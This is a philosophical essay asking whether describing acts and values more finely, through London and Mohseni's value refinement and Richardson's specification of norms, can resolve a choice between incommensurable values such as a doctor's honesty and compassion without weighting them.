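# Can describing acts and values more finely resolve a choice between incommensurable values without weighting them?

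## The choice and the proposed way out

Two values are incommensurable when no common measure determines how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Liberty and equality are a standard example, and many people would add honesty and compassion. Philosophers and decision theorists study such values mainly because they make choices difficult. An agent who must choose between acts that serve different values, but cannot say how those values trade off, seems unable to say which act is best.

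A doctor can tell a patient about a grave prognosis or withhold it. Telling scores 8 out of 10 for honesty and 4 for compassion, or (8, 4), and withholding scores (3, 6). These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common enough. Telling is more honest and withholding is more compassionate, so neither is better on both.

The usual way to get a single ranking out of this is to give each value dimension, meaning each value on which the acts are scored, a weight for how much it counts in an overall score. Let w be the weight on compassion and 1 − w the weight on honesty, with w between 0 and 1. Telling then scores 8(1 − w) + 4w, or 8 − 4w, and withholding scores 3(1 − w) + 6w, or 3 + 3w. The two scores are equal when w is 5/7, roughly 0.71. The doctor should tell if w is lower than that and withhold if it is higher, so withholding ranks first only if one point of compassion is worth more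 than two and a half points of honesty.

Nothing in the scores settles whether it is. An 8 on honesty and a 4 on compassion do not mean that telling is twice as honest as it is compassionate, because each dimension has its own scale. If the doctor marked compassion out of 100, the same two acts would score (8, 40) and (3, 60), and the break-even weight would drop from 0.71 to 0.2, although nothing about the patient had changed. A weight has to convert one scale into the other as well as express how much each value matters, and the doctor has no conversion to hand. (Adding up weighted scores is itself a simplification. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, points out that dimensions need not trade off at a constant rate.)

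### Incommensurable, incomparable, and without a common unit

Writers on this subject use the same few words for different things, so I define them here. Two options are *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good (Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, *Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2025). Two options are *incomparable* when no positive value relation holds between them. Chang explains in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a relation is positive if it describes how two items stand to each other and not merely how they fail to. For example, "better than" is positive, but "not better than" isn't.

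Whether incomparability is a stronger claim than incommensurability depends on how many positive relations there are. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ones, then incommensurable options are also incomparable. If there is a fourth, two options could be incommensurable but still comparable, because the fourth relation could hold between them.

Both notions differ from the mere lack of a common unit, for which Chang reserves the word "incommensurable". There is probably no unit that measures both justice and mercy, but Chang shows that comparison is still possible. For example, we can see even without such a unit that a state policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Incomparable items, however, must lack a common unit, since a unit would give a way to compare them.

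Chang also insists that every comparison is made in some respect. Telling plainly is better than withholding in respect of honesty. The doctor has difficulty only in judging which act is better overall, and even then some pairs of acts are easy to rank without a common unit. An act that scored (7, 3) would be worse than telling plainly in both honesty and compassion, so the doctor could reject it without any view on how the two values trade off.

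### The small improvement argument

A doctor who cannot rank two acts might conclude that they are equally good. Joseph Raz's example of two careers, from 1986, is the best-known reason to resist that conclusion. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other. Now make the legal career slightly better, say with a small rise in salary. It still doesn't seem better than the career in music. The general form of the reasoning is called the small improvement argument, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), set it out in steps. Applied to the careers, it runs:

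1. The legal career is not better than the musical career, and the musical career is not better than the legal career.
2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. Therefore neither of the original careers is better than the other, and they are not equally good either.

The key inference is from step 3 to step 4. Anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. So if the two original careers were equally good, the improved legal career, which is better than the original one, would also be better than the musical career. Step 3 rules that out, so the original careers were not equally good, and step 1 has already excluded the other possibilities.

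The same test works on the doctor's acts. If w were exactly 5/7, telling and withholding would tie at about 5.14, and the slightest improvement to either would break the tie. Suppose the doctor tells the patient in a quieter room, which raises telling's compassion score from 4 to 4.1. It is hard to believe that this would settle the matter for a doctor torn between the two acts, which is some evidence that the acts were not tied.

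Most of the doubt falls on steps 1 and 3, which rest on judgement. Elson gives a reason to accept step 3, using a Swede called Katie who is choosing between polar bears in Manitoba and a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. If neither trip is better, then adding five kronor to the price of the Manitoba trip should not make it the worse of the two. After all, had Katie met the slightly dearer trip first, the comparison with Florida would have seemed just as hard. This is persuasive as a report of how such choices look. It leaves open whether neither option *is* better or whether people merely cannot tell, and there are at least four accounts of what is going on:

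- **Ignorance.** Donald Regan holds that one option is always better, or the two are equally good, and people often don't know which.
- **Vagueness.** For John Broome, "better than" has borderline cases in the way that "bald" does. There is then no definite answer to which of the ordinary relations holds between the two careers.
- **Parity.** Chang argues for a fourth positive relation, "on a par", which can hold between options that are neither better nor worse than each other nor equally good.
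- **Incomparability.** Raz's own view is that no positive relation holds at all.

Philosophers have not settled this. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome concedes that the principle behind his most famous argument for the vagueness account is not true in every case, though he still thinks it holds in common ones. Elson defends the vagueness account without the principle, arguing that vagueness exists anyway and that a theory that needs nothing else is simpler. Chang's case for parity also has critics.

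The accounts differ on whether there is a single correct weight w for the doctor to use. If the problem is ignorance, w has a correct value that the doctor doesn't know. On the vagueness account, several values of w may be equally acceptable ways of making "better overall" precise. If the acts are on a par or incomparable, there may be no correct weight. In each case, the doctor can still ask which weights are admissible, meaning those an agent has not ruled out. As long as some admissible weights lie below 5/7 and others above it, weighting doesn't settle whether to tell or withhold.

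### Why an agent might have no weights

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) list three reasons why an agent might be in this position, two from the philosopher Isaac Levi and one of their own.

One difficulty is lack of time. In this case, a trade-off between honesty and compassion exists, and the doctor might be able to work it out given a month to read and think, but the patient is asking now.

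A deeper possibility is that no single weighting does justice to the claims of both values. In that case, the doctor could not narrow the range of weights to one, even with unlimited time to think.

London and Mohseni add a moral point of their own. Some ethical theories accept that an agent could trade one value against another but hold that doing so would be wrong. In their Kantian example, things have a price, meaning that some quantity of another thing is equivalent to them, but rational agents have dignity, and treating a rational agent as having a price is a fundamental wrong. A doctor who thinks that keeping patients uninformed fails to respect them as rational agents will not ask how much comfort would justify it.

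Even a very large weight on honesty cannot represent such a ban, because with any weight below 1, a big enough gain in compassion still outweighs a given loss of honesty, and the Kantian forbids this exchange. With a weight of exactly 1, compassion no longer counts. Raz makes a related point about companionship, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts. A person offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month will typically be indignant. Raz attributes this to the belief that companionship and money are not exchangeable, rather than to a belief that companionship is worth more. He thinks that holding the first belief is part of what makes someone capable of companionship.

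The Kantian reason for refusing weights has its own difficulties. Many ordinary decisions bring some material benefit at some risk to persons, and refusing all trade-offs would seem to forbid many of them. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, which is meant to let a Kantian act in such cases without putting a price on anyone. Dignity also may not belong among the scores at all. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that when Kant places humanity beyond price, he is best understood as making a claim about the status of persons, not about an amount of value. If Bader is right, scoring dignity out of ten already misdescribes what the Kantian cares about. The moral reason for refusing weights would then also be a reason to treat some considerations as limits on which acts are available, before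 any scoring begins.

### The proposal, and what would count as success

London and Mohseni suggest examining the acts more closely instead of trying to settle the weights. "Tell the patient" is a coarse description that covers both reading out survival statistics in a corridor and having a long conversation that starts from what the patient wants to know. The score of (8, 4) applies to the coarse act as a whole. A refinement replaces that act with two or more distinct ways of doing it, here called variants, each with its own scores on honesty and compassion. If one variant is at least as good as every other option on both values, the doctor can choose it without knowing w. In London and Mohseni's phrase, this "bypasses rather than resolves" the uncertainty about weights. They build the idea into a formal model of choice and prove that, if the agent's uncertainty allows for such a variant,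 the chance of finding one is above zero, though they don't guarantee that the agent will find one. Levi, by contrast, treats inquiry into one's values as a search for their weights.

An act passes the test for success if it is at least as good as every other available act on each value and better on at least one. London and Mohseni call this multi-value dominance. Neither of the doctor's original acts passes, because telling scores two points lower on compassion and withholding scores five points lower on honesty. An act would beat both if it scored at least 8 on honesty and at least 6 on compassion, and exceeded at least one of those scores.

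Any such act scores at least as high as telling and withholding on both honesty and compassion. The difference between its overall score and that of either alternative is (1 − w) times the honesty difference plus w times the compassion difference, which cannot be negative for any w between 0 and 1. No weighting therefore ranks the act below either alternative, so choosing it requires no weights. The doctor who lacks time, the doctor who thinks no unique trade-off exists and the doctor who refuses to trade can all choose it, provided that honesty and compassion are the only values at stake and that the scores are right.

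How much the doctor gains from this depends on what justifies a choice. Under the standard called optimization, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, so if telling and withholding are incommensurable, the doctor can't justify either until a better option appears. Amartya Sen's weaker standard, maximization, requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other. The doctor may then already do either, but should do a dominating act instead if one is found. Chang rejects maximization and requires some positive relation between the options, which can be parity. An act that is better than its rivals on one value and no worse on the other satisfies all three standards, while neither of the doctor's acts does so under its coarse description.

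## Describing the acts more finely

London and Mohseni model refinement in a version of decision theory that gives an exact meaning to the score of a coarse act, such as the 8 that telling gets for honesty.

### Acts as propositions

Most textbooks on decision theory treat acts, states of the world and outcomes as three different kinds of thing. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that all three are propositions, and in 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved conditions under which an agent's preferences among propositions can be represented by assigning each a probability and a utility. "The doctor tells the patient", "the patient already suspects" and "the patient sleeps badly tonight" are all propositions. Each has a probability, which is how strongly the agent believes it, and a utility, which is how much the agent would welcome its being true. An act is a proposition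 that the agent can make true.

A coarsely described act can come true in several ways. Its utility is the average of the utilities of those ways, where each counts in proportion to how probable it is if the agent does the act. If S₁ to Sₙ are mutually exclusive and cover every case, then

U(A) = U(A and S₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + U(A and Sₙ) × P(Sₙ given A).

Suppose for now that honesty is the only value. A doctor who tells might use plain words, which scores 9, or medical terms that the patient will only half follow, which scores 7. If the two are equally likely, telling scores 8. These scores are invented, like the original ones. The coarse act of telling has no definite value without a probability for each way of doing it, though it may seem odd at first to assign probabilities to something that is up to the doctor.

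In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, one can split any proposition other than a contradiction into more specific ones, without end. London and Mohseni imagine an ideal agent who has considered every such distinction and settled the value of every possible act. Real agents start with a small part of the full set of propositions and have no settled view about the rest. For example, the full set always included "The doctor tells the patient in plain words", but a doctor who had thought only of telling and withholding had not yet considered it.

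### Splitting an act in two

The basic step is a *binary refinement*, which replaces an act A on the agent's current list with two variants, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". B₁ and B₂ are propositions that the agent has not considered before, and exactly one of them is true whenever the agent does A. For the doctor, the list {tell, withhold} becomes {tell in plain words, tell in medical terms, withhold}. Any way of telling falls under one of the two variants, so the doctor loses no option. Repeated two-way splits can produce any finite number of variants, which is why London and Mohseni prove their results for two.

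Some good acts are not versions of any act already on the list. For example, the doctor might think of asking the patient how much she wants to know before deciding whether to tell her anything. To allow for such acts, London and Mohseni let the list include a *catch-all* act, which stands for whatever the agent has not thought of. Thinking of a new act then counts as splitting the catch-all into that act and everything still unthought of.

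### Why refining is expected to help

Before describing the act of telling more finely, the doctor doesn't know how its variants will score. London and Mohseni represent this uncertainty by a probability distribution over three numbers: the utilities u₁ and u₂ that the agent will assign to the two variants, and the probability q that the agent will assign to the first variant, given that it does A. They then impose two conditions.

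One is the *Refinement Reflection Principle*, which requires an agent's present valuation of an act to equal the valuation it expects to have after refining it:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Here U₀(A) is the present utility of A, and E is the average over everything that refinement might reveal. A doctor who scores telling at 8 may think reflection could raise or lower the score, but must expect the possible changes to average to zero. If the doctor expects to score telling at 6 after reflection, the principle requires a score of 6 now.

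The other condition, *refinement uncertainty*, is only that the agent gives some positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. Given both conditions, London and Mohseni prove that refining an act which is currently the best, or tied for best, raises the expected utility of the agent's best option. The proof is short:

1. After refining A, the agent can choose either variant, so its best option is worth at least the larger of u₁ and u₂.
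2. The larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any average of them that gives some weight to each. So whenever u₁ and u₂ differ and q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the better variant is worth more than q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are equal, the better variant is worth exactly that average.
3. Since the agent thinks a difference is possible, the expected utility of the better variant is greater than the expected value of the average.
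4. By the Refinement Reflection Principle, the expected value of the average is U₀(A), and this was the utility of the agent's best option before refining.

The doctor scores telling at 8 because plain words and medical terms are equally likely. After noticing the difference, the doctor can use plain words and get a 9, a gain of one point. London and Mohseni compare choosing a coarse act to buying a bundle without knowing exactly what is in it. Refining the act is like opening the bundle and taking the best item.

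The size of the gain depends on what the doctor would have done anyway. If the doctor was already 90% likely to use plain words, the coarse act was worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7, or 8.8, and choosing plain words deliberately adds only 0.2. If the doctor was certain to use plain words, it adds nothing, which is why step 2 needs q to be strictly between 0 and 1. This limits the theorem, because a conscientious doctor who decides to tell will usually go on to choose a good way of telling, so a sensible score for telling already reflects most of the good ways the doctor knows about. The remaining gain comes from variants the doctor would not otherwise have thought of.

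The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular refinement can disappoint. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the two variants of telling score 10 and 9 or that they score 7 and 6, with both variants equally probable in either case. The averages are 9.5 and 6.5, so telling scores 8 now, as the principle requires. After refining, the best variant will be worth either 10 or 7, for an expected 8.5. In the bad case the doctor expected an 8 and gets a 7. Refining did not make telling any worse, though, since a doctor who told without refining would have got 6.5 on average in that case.

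Refining an act that is not currently the best may gain nothing. Withholding scores 3 for honesty, and if it splits into variants that score 4 and 2, the doctor will still tell. Splitting it is worthwhile only if some variant might score above 8. London and Mohseni also assume at this stage that refining takes no time or effort. When it does, the expected gain has to outweigh the time and effort spent.

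### Variants the agent can choose

The theorem assumes that the agent can pick the better variant. The doctor can choose to tell the patient in private, but can't choose "Tell the patient, and she takes it calmly", even though that is a legitimate proposition and a more specific description of telling.

Suppose telling the patient scores 7 for compassion if she takes the news calmly and 1 if she doesn't, with even chances, so that telling scores 4 on average. Withholding the news scores 6. If "tell, and she takes it calmly" counted as an act, it would beat withholding by a point, and a doctor who cared only about compassion would tell her. But the doctor can't choose how she reacts, and would be choosing an even chance of 7 or 1, which is worth less than withholding.

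The distinction could still be useful as information. If the patient's sister can reliably predict the reaction, the doctor can ask her first. If the patient will be calm, the doctor tells her (7), and if not, the doctor withholds (6). The expected score is then 6.5, half a point more than withholding regardless. The statistician I. J. Good described this kind of gain in 1967, when he proved that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility under fairly broad conditions. The benefit comes from matching an existing act to the facts, so distinguishing the patient's possible reactions without finding out which one will occur brings no benefit.

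The requirement that the results be acts excludes such splits. The definition of binary refinement would allow them on its own, because it requires only two new propositions that divide the act between them. London and Mohseni note that an agent may have only finitely many acts, because its control over what it does has limited precision, even if it can keep drawing finer distinctions about the world.

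Many important distinctions don't correspond to different options the agent could choose. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) gives the example of a new parent who realises that the child's sociability affects how much they enjoy being in company. The parent has learned something that matters to the decision to have a child, but they could not have chosen to have a sociable one.

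In other cases the agent has partial control. A doctor can't ensure that the patient feels supported, but can sit down, speak slowly and stop for questions. The doctor should divide the act of telling into variants based on those choices, and average over the patient's possible responses within each variant.

### The orange

London and Mohseni introduce refinement with a story about an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. They see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. Then they talk and learn that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees, while the baker wants the rind for pastries. "Divide the orange" covers several different divisions, and one of them gives both everything they wanted.

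The story fits the theorem well. Suppose the arborist scores having the seeds at 10 and having only the rind at 0, and the baker scores them the other way round. If each thinks they are equally likely to get the seeds or the rind, dividing the orange is worth 5 to each. Describing the division more finely shows that giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker is worth 10 to both.

The orange example is a less useful guide when a single agent has two values. The orange can be divided so that the baker gets the rind and the arborist loses nothing they care about. The doctor can't give one part of the conversation to honesty and another to compassion, because both values apply to everything the doctor says. Softening the prognosis by blurring it is more compassionate but less honest. The doctor needs a single way of acting that does well on both values, and the orange example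 gives no reason to think one exists.

The two cases also differ in control. The arborist can't bring about the good division alone, because the baker has to agree to it. Agreement between two people also helps justify a deal, because each can accept or refuse it on their own behalf. Honesty and compassion cannot consent, so the doctor has to judge whether an act respects both values.

### Expecting what one has not thought of

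The Refinement Reflection Principle requires an agent to have expectations about the results of drawing distinctions it has not yet drawn, and one might doubt that anyone can. Philosophers discuss this problem under the heading of *awareness growth*, which means coming to recognise possibilities one had not considered. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say that people can often predict that they will become more aware, but never what they will become aware of.

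The doubt is much stronger for the catch-all than for an ordinary act. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson describes someone who has been given a wrapped book and thinks it is either a novel or a collection of poems. This person might then realize that poems can be in verse or in prose. De Canson reports a consensus that this refines a possibility already under consideration, and the doctor who notices two ways of telling is in the same position. But suppose the person has never heard of short stories and then learns about them. To call this a refinement, one has to say that the person already had a catch-all possibility in mind, with some probability attached. Richard Bradley asks how anyone could choose that probability while knowing nothing about what the catch-all contains. He prefers to define an agent's attitudes only over the possibilities it is aware of. De Canson thinks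 the case against catch-alls is unfounded and that all awareness growth is refinement.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a way to value the catch-all, which covers the eventualities an agent can't list. They are replying to L. A. Paul, who argues that the principles of rational choice give no guidance when one option, such as becoming a parent, would be a transformative experience. Someone who prefers parenthood in every eventuality they can list can consistently prefer to remain childless overall, because they may think parenthood would go badly in the eventualities they can't list. This shows that people can have a value for the catch-all, but Paul wants to know what could justify it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the agent should ask how someone with greater awareness, but otherwise just like them, would judge the outcome. If unsure, the agent should use their own expectation of that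 judgement. With some further assumptions, the present value of an outcome then equals its expected value after awareness has grown, which is close to what London and Mohseni require for acts.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that those expectations come from similar decisions in the past. Someone may have learned that career changes bring surprises, some moderately good and some moderately bad. Similarly, a doctor who has given many bad prognoses may know that an hour's thought usually turns up a better way to give one, without knowing what that way will be this time. A newly qualified doctor has much less experience to draw on. Steele and Stefánsson admit that their principle may rarely apply, because the agent must be able to entertain the possible future valuations and expect no change for the worse in itself apart from the growth in awareness.

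This answer seems to me good enough for ordinary refinements, because the theorem needs only weak assumptions. The present score must not be biased in a direction the doctor could predict, and the variants of telling must be such that they might differ. The doctor doesn't have to imagine those variants or assign a precise probability to any particular pair of scores.

The catch-all needs a different argument. Nobody can decide to do "something I have not thought of", so it can't be the doctor's current best act in any useful sense. But the doctor can keep the option of telling while looking for new ideas. If there is any chance of finding an act that scores above 8, searching raises the expected score of the best act available, as long as searching has no drawbacks and doesn't change the score of telling. This argument doesn't require the Refinement Reflection Principle or an exact probability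 for the catch-all. Bradley's objection applies again if searching has drawbacks, because the doctor then needs some estimate of how likely a better idea is.

(A related dispute concerns the probabilities of possibilities that the agent already had in mind. A rule called Reverse Bayesianism says that they should keep the same ratios to one another when awareness grows. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani by separating the change in awareness from the change in belief that follows it. London and Mohseni relax the rule, so that thinking about how to tell can make the doctor more or less likely to tell at all. Their theorem doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the only probability it uses is q, which concerns how the doctor would tell if they did.)

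### Trusting one's later judgement

Even an agent who can form expectations about its later valuations might have reason not to defer to them. London and Mohseni model their principle on an older one about belief, Reflection, which says that a person's present confidence in a claim should equal their expected future confidence in it. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert, and notes that the principle faces many apparent counterexamples. For example, a doctor who dreads the conversation may know that after an hour of reflection they will have found reasons to put it off. They expect to score telling lower in an hour, but shouldn't lower the score now. Steele and Stefánsson's version avoids this case because it requires deference only to a future self that has become more aware without becoming worse in some other way.

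Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine when violating Reflection is incoherent. Their test is whether a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent could offer it a series of bets that is bound to lose the agent money. In one example, an agent will become certain that a coin landed heads if it did, but will stay at 50% if it landed tails. The agent is 50% confident in heads now, but its expected future confidence is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%, so it violates Reflection. If the agent always knows its own degrees of belief, the bookmaker can exploit it. If it is unsure of them, whether the violation is incoherent depends on the details, including whether the agent knows that it reliably acts on its beliefs. An agent that knows this can work out its beliefs from its actions, and the violation disappears. If its actions reflect its beliefs only noisily,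 the violation can persist and may be rational.

London and Mohseni's agents are uncertain about their own values, so they may well be unsure what their present valuations are. Zollman and Dorst find Reflection least secure in the analogous case for beliefs, where an agent is unsure what its present beliefs are. Their results concern only beliefs, but the analogy suggests that the Refinement Reflection Principle is a substantive assumption rather than a plain requirement of coherence.

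The case for thinking before acting may hold even without Reflection, however. In the coin example, the agent who is unsure of its own beliefs should still postpone any decision about the coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent will later know that it did, and if it lands tails, the agent will be no worse informed than it is now. Zollman and Dorst conclude that an agent can value its future judgement in this sense without satisfying Reflection. A weaker condition of this kind might also be enough to support refinement, although London and Mohseni's proof uses Reflection.

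### Learning about values, or about options?

London and Mohseni call the process *value refinement*, and they claim that it is more than gathering information. Their main evidence comes from situations with more than one party, where more information can leave an agent worse off because others respond to it. They argue that refinement is still expected to help there, because it lets both players gain in some games that began as pure conflict and gives both sides a better deal in bargaining when they value different parts of a resource. If they are right, refinement has benefits beyond those Good described, but it doesn't follow that the agent has learned anything about its values.

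The theorem for a single agent applies even when the agent has nothing to learn about the values. Suppose the doctor is sure that honesty, in this case, means getting the patient to understand the relevant facts, and that plain words convey 90% of them while medical terms convey 70%. Refinement still takes the doctor from an 8 to a 9, because the doctor has found a better option without changing the account of honesty.

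Refinement can be treated as ordinary information-gathering if the doctor could have named the specific ways of telling in advance and was unsure only how good each one was. This doesn't work if the doctor had not thought of them, because Good's theorem takes the list of options as fixed. So I think London and Mohseni are right that refinement isn't just gathering evidence, but mainly because it adds options, not because it changes values.

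Refining an act can involve learning about values as well as facts. Suppose the doctor considers explaining the prognosis but giving survival figures only if the patient asks for them. To score that variant, the doctor might need to know how many patients ask, which is a question of fact. The doctor might also need to decide whether staying silent about the figures is a failure of honesty, which is a question of value. The model represents both kinds of uncertainty as uncertainty about the numbers u₁ and u₂, so the difference between them doesn't affect the theorem.

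London and Mohseni describe the change in values in two ways that are hard to combine. When they contrast their approach with Levi's search for weights, they write that inquiry "can alter values themselves". Elsewhere they say that the changes they model come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses", not from a transformation of the agent's preferences. The second, more modest description fits the model better, since the agent keeps its values and extends its scores to acts it had not considered. But it doesn't explain how the agent should arrive at those scores. A doctor who isn't sure whether silence about the survival figures is dishonest could keep describing the act more finely for a long time without finding out.

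## Describing the values more finely

A doctor who can't decide whether silence about the survival figures is dishonest needs a more precise idea of honesty. London and Mohseni's account of dilemmas doesn't provide one. They write that refinement can "reveal unrecognized dimensions of value", but when they model a conflict between values, they fix the list of value dimensions in advance and let the agent refine only its acts. Their agent can discover a new way of telling the patient and learn how honest it is, but it can't revise what honesty requires or find out that "compassion" was a name for two different things.

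In *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, Tomlinson discusses a medical case that raises questions about both acts and values. A patient asks about the results of a spinal scan, which shows inconclusive signs of a serious condition. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress think the physician may withhold the bad possibility until further tests are done, but Tomlinson points out that they don't explain how. The physician might say that nobody can be sure until the test is repeated, and suggest going over the results then. Or the physician might say that there is nothing to worry about, which is a lie. Distinguishing these two responses describes the act of withholding more finely.

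If the patient agrees to wait, Tomlinson sees no conflict between waiting and respecting the patient's autonomy. But the patient agrees without knowing what the physician has seen, and one might doubt that such agreement is enough for autonomy. Describing the physician's words in more detail will not remove that doubt, because the doubt is about what autonomy requires.

A person can describe a value more finely by making it more precise, which changes how some acts score on it, or by splitting it into several dimensions, which gives each act more scores. Greater precision can make an act best on every value, but splitting a value can mean that an act that was best on every value no longer is.

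### Making a norm more precise

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people can often resolve a moral conflict by adding clauses to one of the norms that produce it, about when, how, by whom or towards whom the norm applies. Richardson calls this *specification* and, in the book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), extended it to the ultimate ends that people pursue.

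In one of Richardson's examples, lawyers ought to pursue their clients' interests by all lawful means, and it is wrong to damage someone's reputation by knowingly distorting their testimony. These norms conflict when a lawyer could lawfully help a client by distorting what a witness said. The conflict disappears if the lawyer's duty is instead to use all means that are both lawful and ethical.

The usual alternative is to balance the norms, which means judging which is weightier in the case at hand. Tomlinson explains why this can look unsatisfactory. Beauchamp and Childress imagine a physician who has promised her son a trip to the library but stays at the hospital for an emergency that only she can handle. They say the life at stake is a good and sufficient reason to break the promise. Tomlinson replies that they have given no reason for ranking the life above the promise. Nobody needs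 a reason in such an easy case, but when people disagree about which duty is weightier, balancing leaves them with nothing further to argue about. A specified norm at least gives them a general statement to examine.

Richardson still needs a way to tell good specifications from bad ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, he follows John Rawls in holding that people can revise a particular judgement to fit a principle or revise the principle to fit the judgement. They "prune and adjust" until the norms they accept on reflection support one another. A good specification increases this mutual support. Richardson says that the competing considerations may end up "not so much compared as transformed". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held instead that reason can settle a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general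 and better founded than either.

To illustrate the method with invented scores, suppose the doctor considers explaining the prognosis but giving survival figures only if the patient asks. The doctor at first thinks that honesty means volunteering every relevant fact, and scores this act (6, 7). It beats withholding (3, 6) on both values but is less honest than the original act of telling (8, 4). On reflection, the doctor decides that honesty towards patients means never giving them a false belief about their illness and answering every question truthfully. Not volunteering the figures no longer counts against the new act, which now scores (8, 7) and is at least as good as both alternatives on each value.

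But the doctor also has to rescore withholding. A patient who asks nothing and hears nothing has received no false answer, so withholding is fairly honest under the new definition. If the doctor finds that absurd, the definition is too permissive. The doctor might add that honesty also forbids leaving patients with false beliefs that matter to their decisions. Withholding then goes back to 3, because the patient still expects to recover, while the new act keeps its 8 as long as the patient understands that the illness is grave. The doctor has used a judgement about one act to correct the norm, then used the corrected norm to score another act.

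### Can one tailor a norm to the answer one wants?

This method may make conflicts too easy to resolve, because almost any conflict will disappear if one is free to write exceptions into one of the norms. A doctor who would rather avoid the conversation could specify honesty as "tell patients what they can bear to hear", and withholding information would then count as honest.

Richardson's answer is the coherence test. A specified norm is a general commitment, so it has to fit everything else the person accepts, including judgements about other cases. A doctor who accepts the norm "Tell patients what they can bear to hear" would have to allow a surgeon to hide the risks of an operation from any nervous patient. The doctor presumably also believes that patients must understand an operation before they consent to it, and so can't keep both norms as they stand.

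This rules out crude tailoring, but it can still allow more than one specification. In the lawyer's case, one could qualify the other norm instead, so that it is wrong to distort testimony except where the law allows it and a client's defence requires it. That removes the conflict just as well, but favours the client over the witness. Most people would probably say it fits badly with their beliefs about truthfulness in court. But someone who thinks of a trial as a contest between two advocates might find it fits well, and it isn't clear how coherence would settle the disagreement.

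Tomlinson suspects that specification and coherence both rely on balancing, though he doesn't argue for this in the paper. The lawyers' example gives some support to his suspicion, since someone has to decide which norm should give way. *Principlism's Balancing Act* makes a related objection to Beauchamp and Childress's framework, which combines specification with balancing. It argues that both processes appeal to human goods and evils, so the framework needs an account of well-being that it doesn't have. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) accepts that basic values are vague and often conflict, but objects that specification produces a large set of rules, and argues that it is better to weigh the values in each application.

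Richardson also allows people to revise their standard of coherence. The purpose is to keep the deliberator in charge, so that coherence doesn't become a new master value that everything is measured against. But someone who can adjust both the norms and the test for good norms has a lot of room to reach a conclusion they already favoured.

Even so, specification can be more than hidden weighting. A weight on honesty would apply to all the doctor's choices. The judgement that a doctor may leave out survival figures until the patient asks might reflect a view about which consideration should give way in that situation, but the doctor can hold it without any view about how honesty and compassion trade off elsewhere. The method therefore helps a doctor who has no general weights. It helps less if the doctor can't say which consideration should give way even in this situation, or thinks that neither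 should.

### Splitting a value can undo a win

Suppose the doctor finds that telling the patient in private, with plenty of time for questions, scores (9, 7). This beats withholding, which scores (3, 6), on both values, so the doctor apparently doesn't need weights.

A colleague then asks what the compassion scores include. The doctor realises that they cover both sparing the patient distress now and making sure the patient has support later. Telling in private scores 5 for sparing distress and 9 for later support, because the news is frightening but allows the family to prepare. Withholding scores 9 and 3. These numbers are also invented.

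| | Honesty | Sparing distress now | Support later | Compassion, as first scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell in private | 9 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Withhold | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Telling is no longer better on every dimension, since withholding scores four points higher on sparing distress, even though the acts themselves haven't changed. The compassion scores of 7 and 6 were averages that gave equal weight to the two parts of compassion, and the doctor had chosen that weight without noticing.

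The result depends on s, the share of compassion that consists in later support. Telling scores 5(1 − s) + 9s = 5 + 4s for compassion, and withholding scores 9(1 − s) + 3s = 9 − 6s. The two are equal when s is 0.4. If s is only 0.25, telling scores 6 and withholding 7.5, and the original conflict between honesty and compassion returns. A doctor whose patient has only days to live might well think s should be this low.

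Dominance removes only the need for weights between dimensions. London and Mohseni's result takes each dimension's scores as given, so it does not rule out weights within a dimension. The doctor who refused to trade honesty against compassion may have traded fear today against support next month in scoring compassion. Scoring honesty could also involve a trade-off, for example between saying nothing false and making sure that the patient understands.

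Splitting a dimension can't create a win if the old score was a weighted average of the new ones, with the same positive weights for every act. If one act is at least as good as another on every part of compassion, and better on some part, its average is higher too, so any act that wins on the finer list would also have won on the coarser one. Splitting can remove a win, though, as the table shows. This makes it a useful test of an apparent winner, because if the act still wins after the split, the doctor didn't need the hidden weight to choose it.

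Telling may still be the right choice even though it no longer dominates withholding. It scores six points higher than withholding on honesty and on support, and four points lower on sparing distress now. If the doctor gives the three dimensions weights that add up to 1, telling comes out ahead as long as sparing distress now gets less than 0.6. But a doctor who argues this way is weighting the values after all.

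### Which dimensions are the right ones?

If the verdict depends on how the doctor divides up the values, we need a reason to prefer one division to another. Otherwise, someone who wanted to defend withholding could keep splitting values until withholding ranked first on one of them, and someone who wanted to defend telling could merge values until the one that counted against telling was no longer separate.

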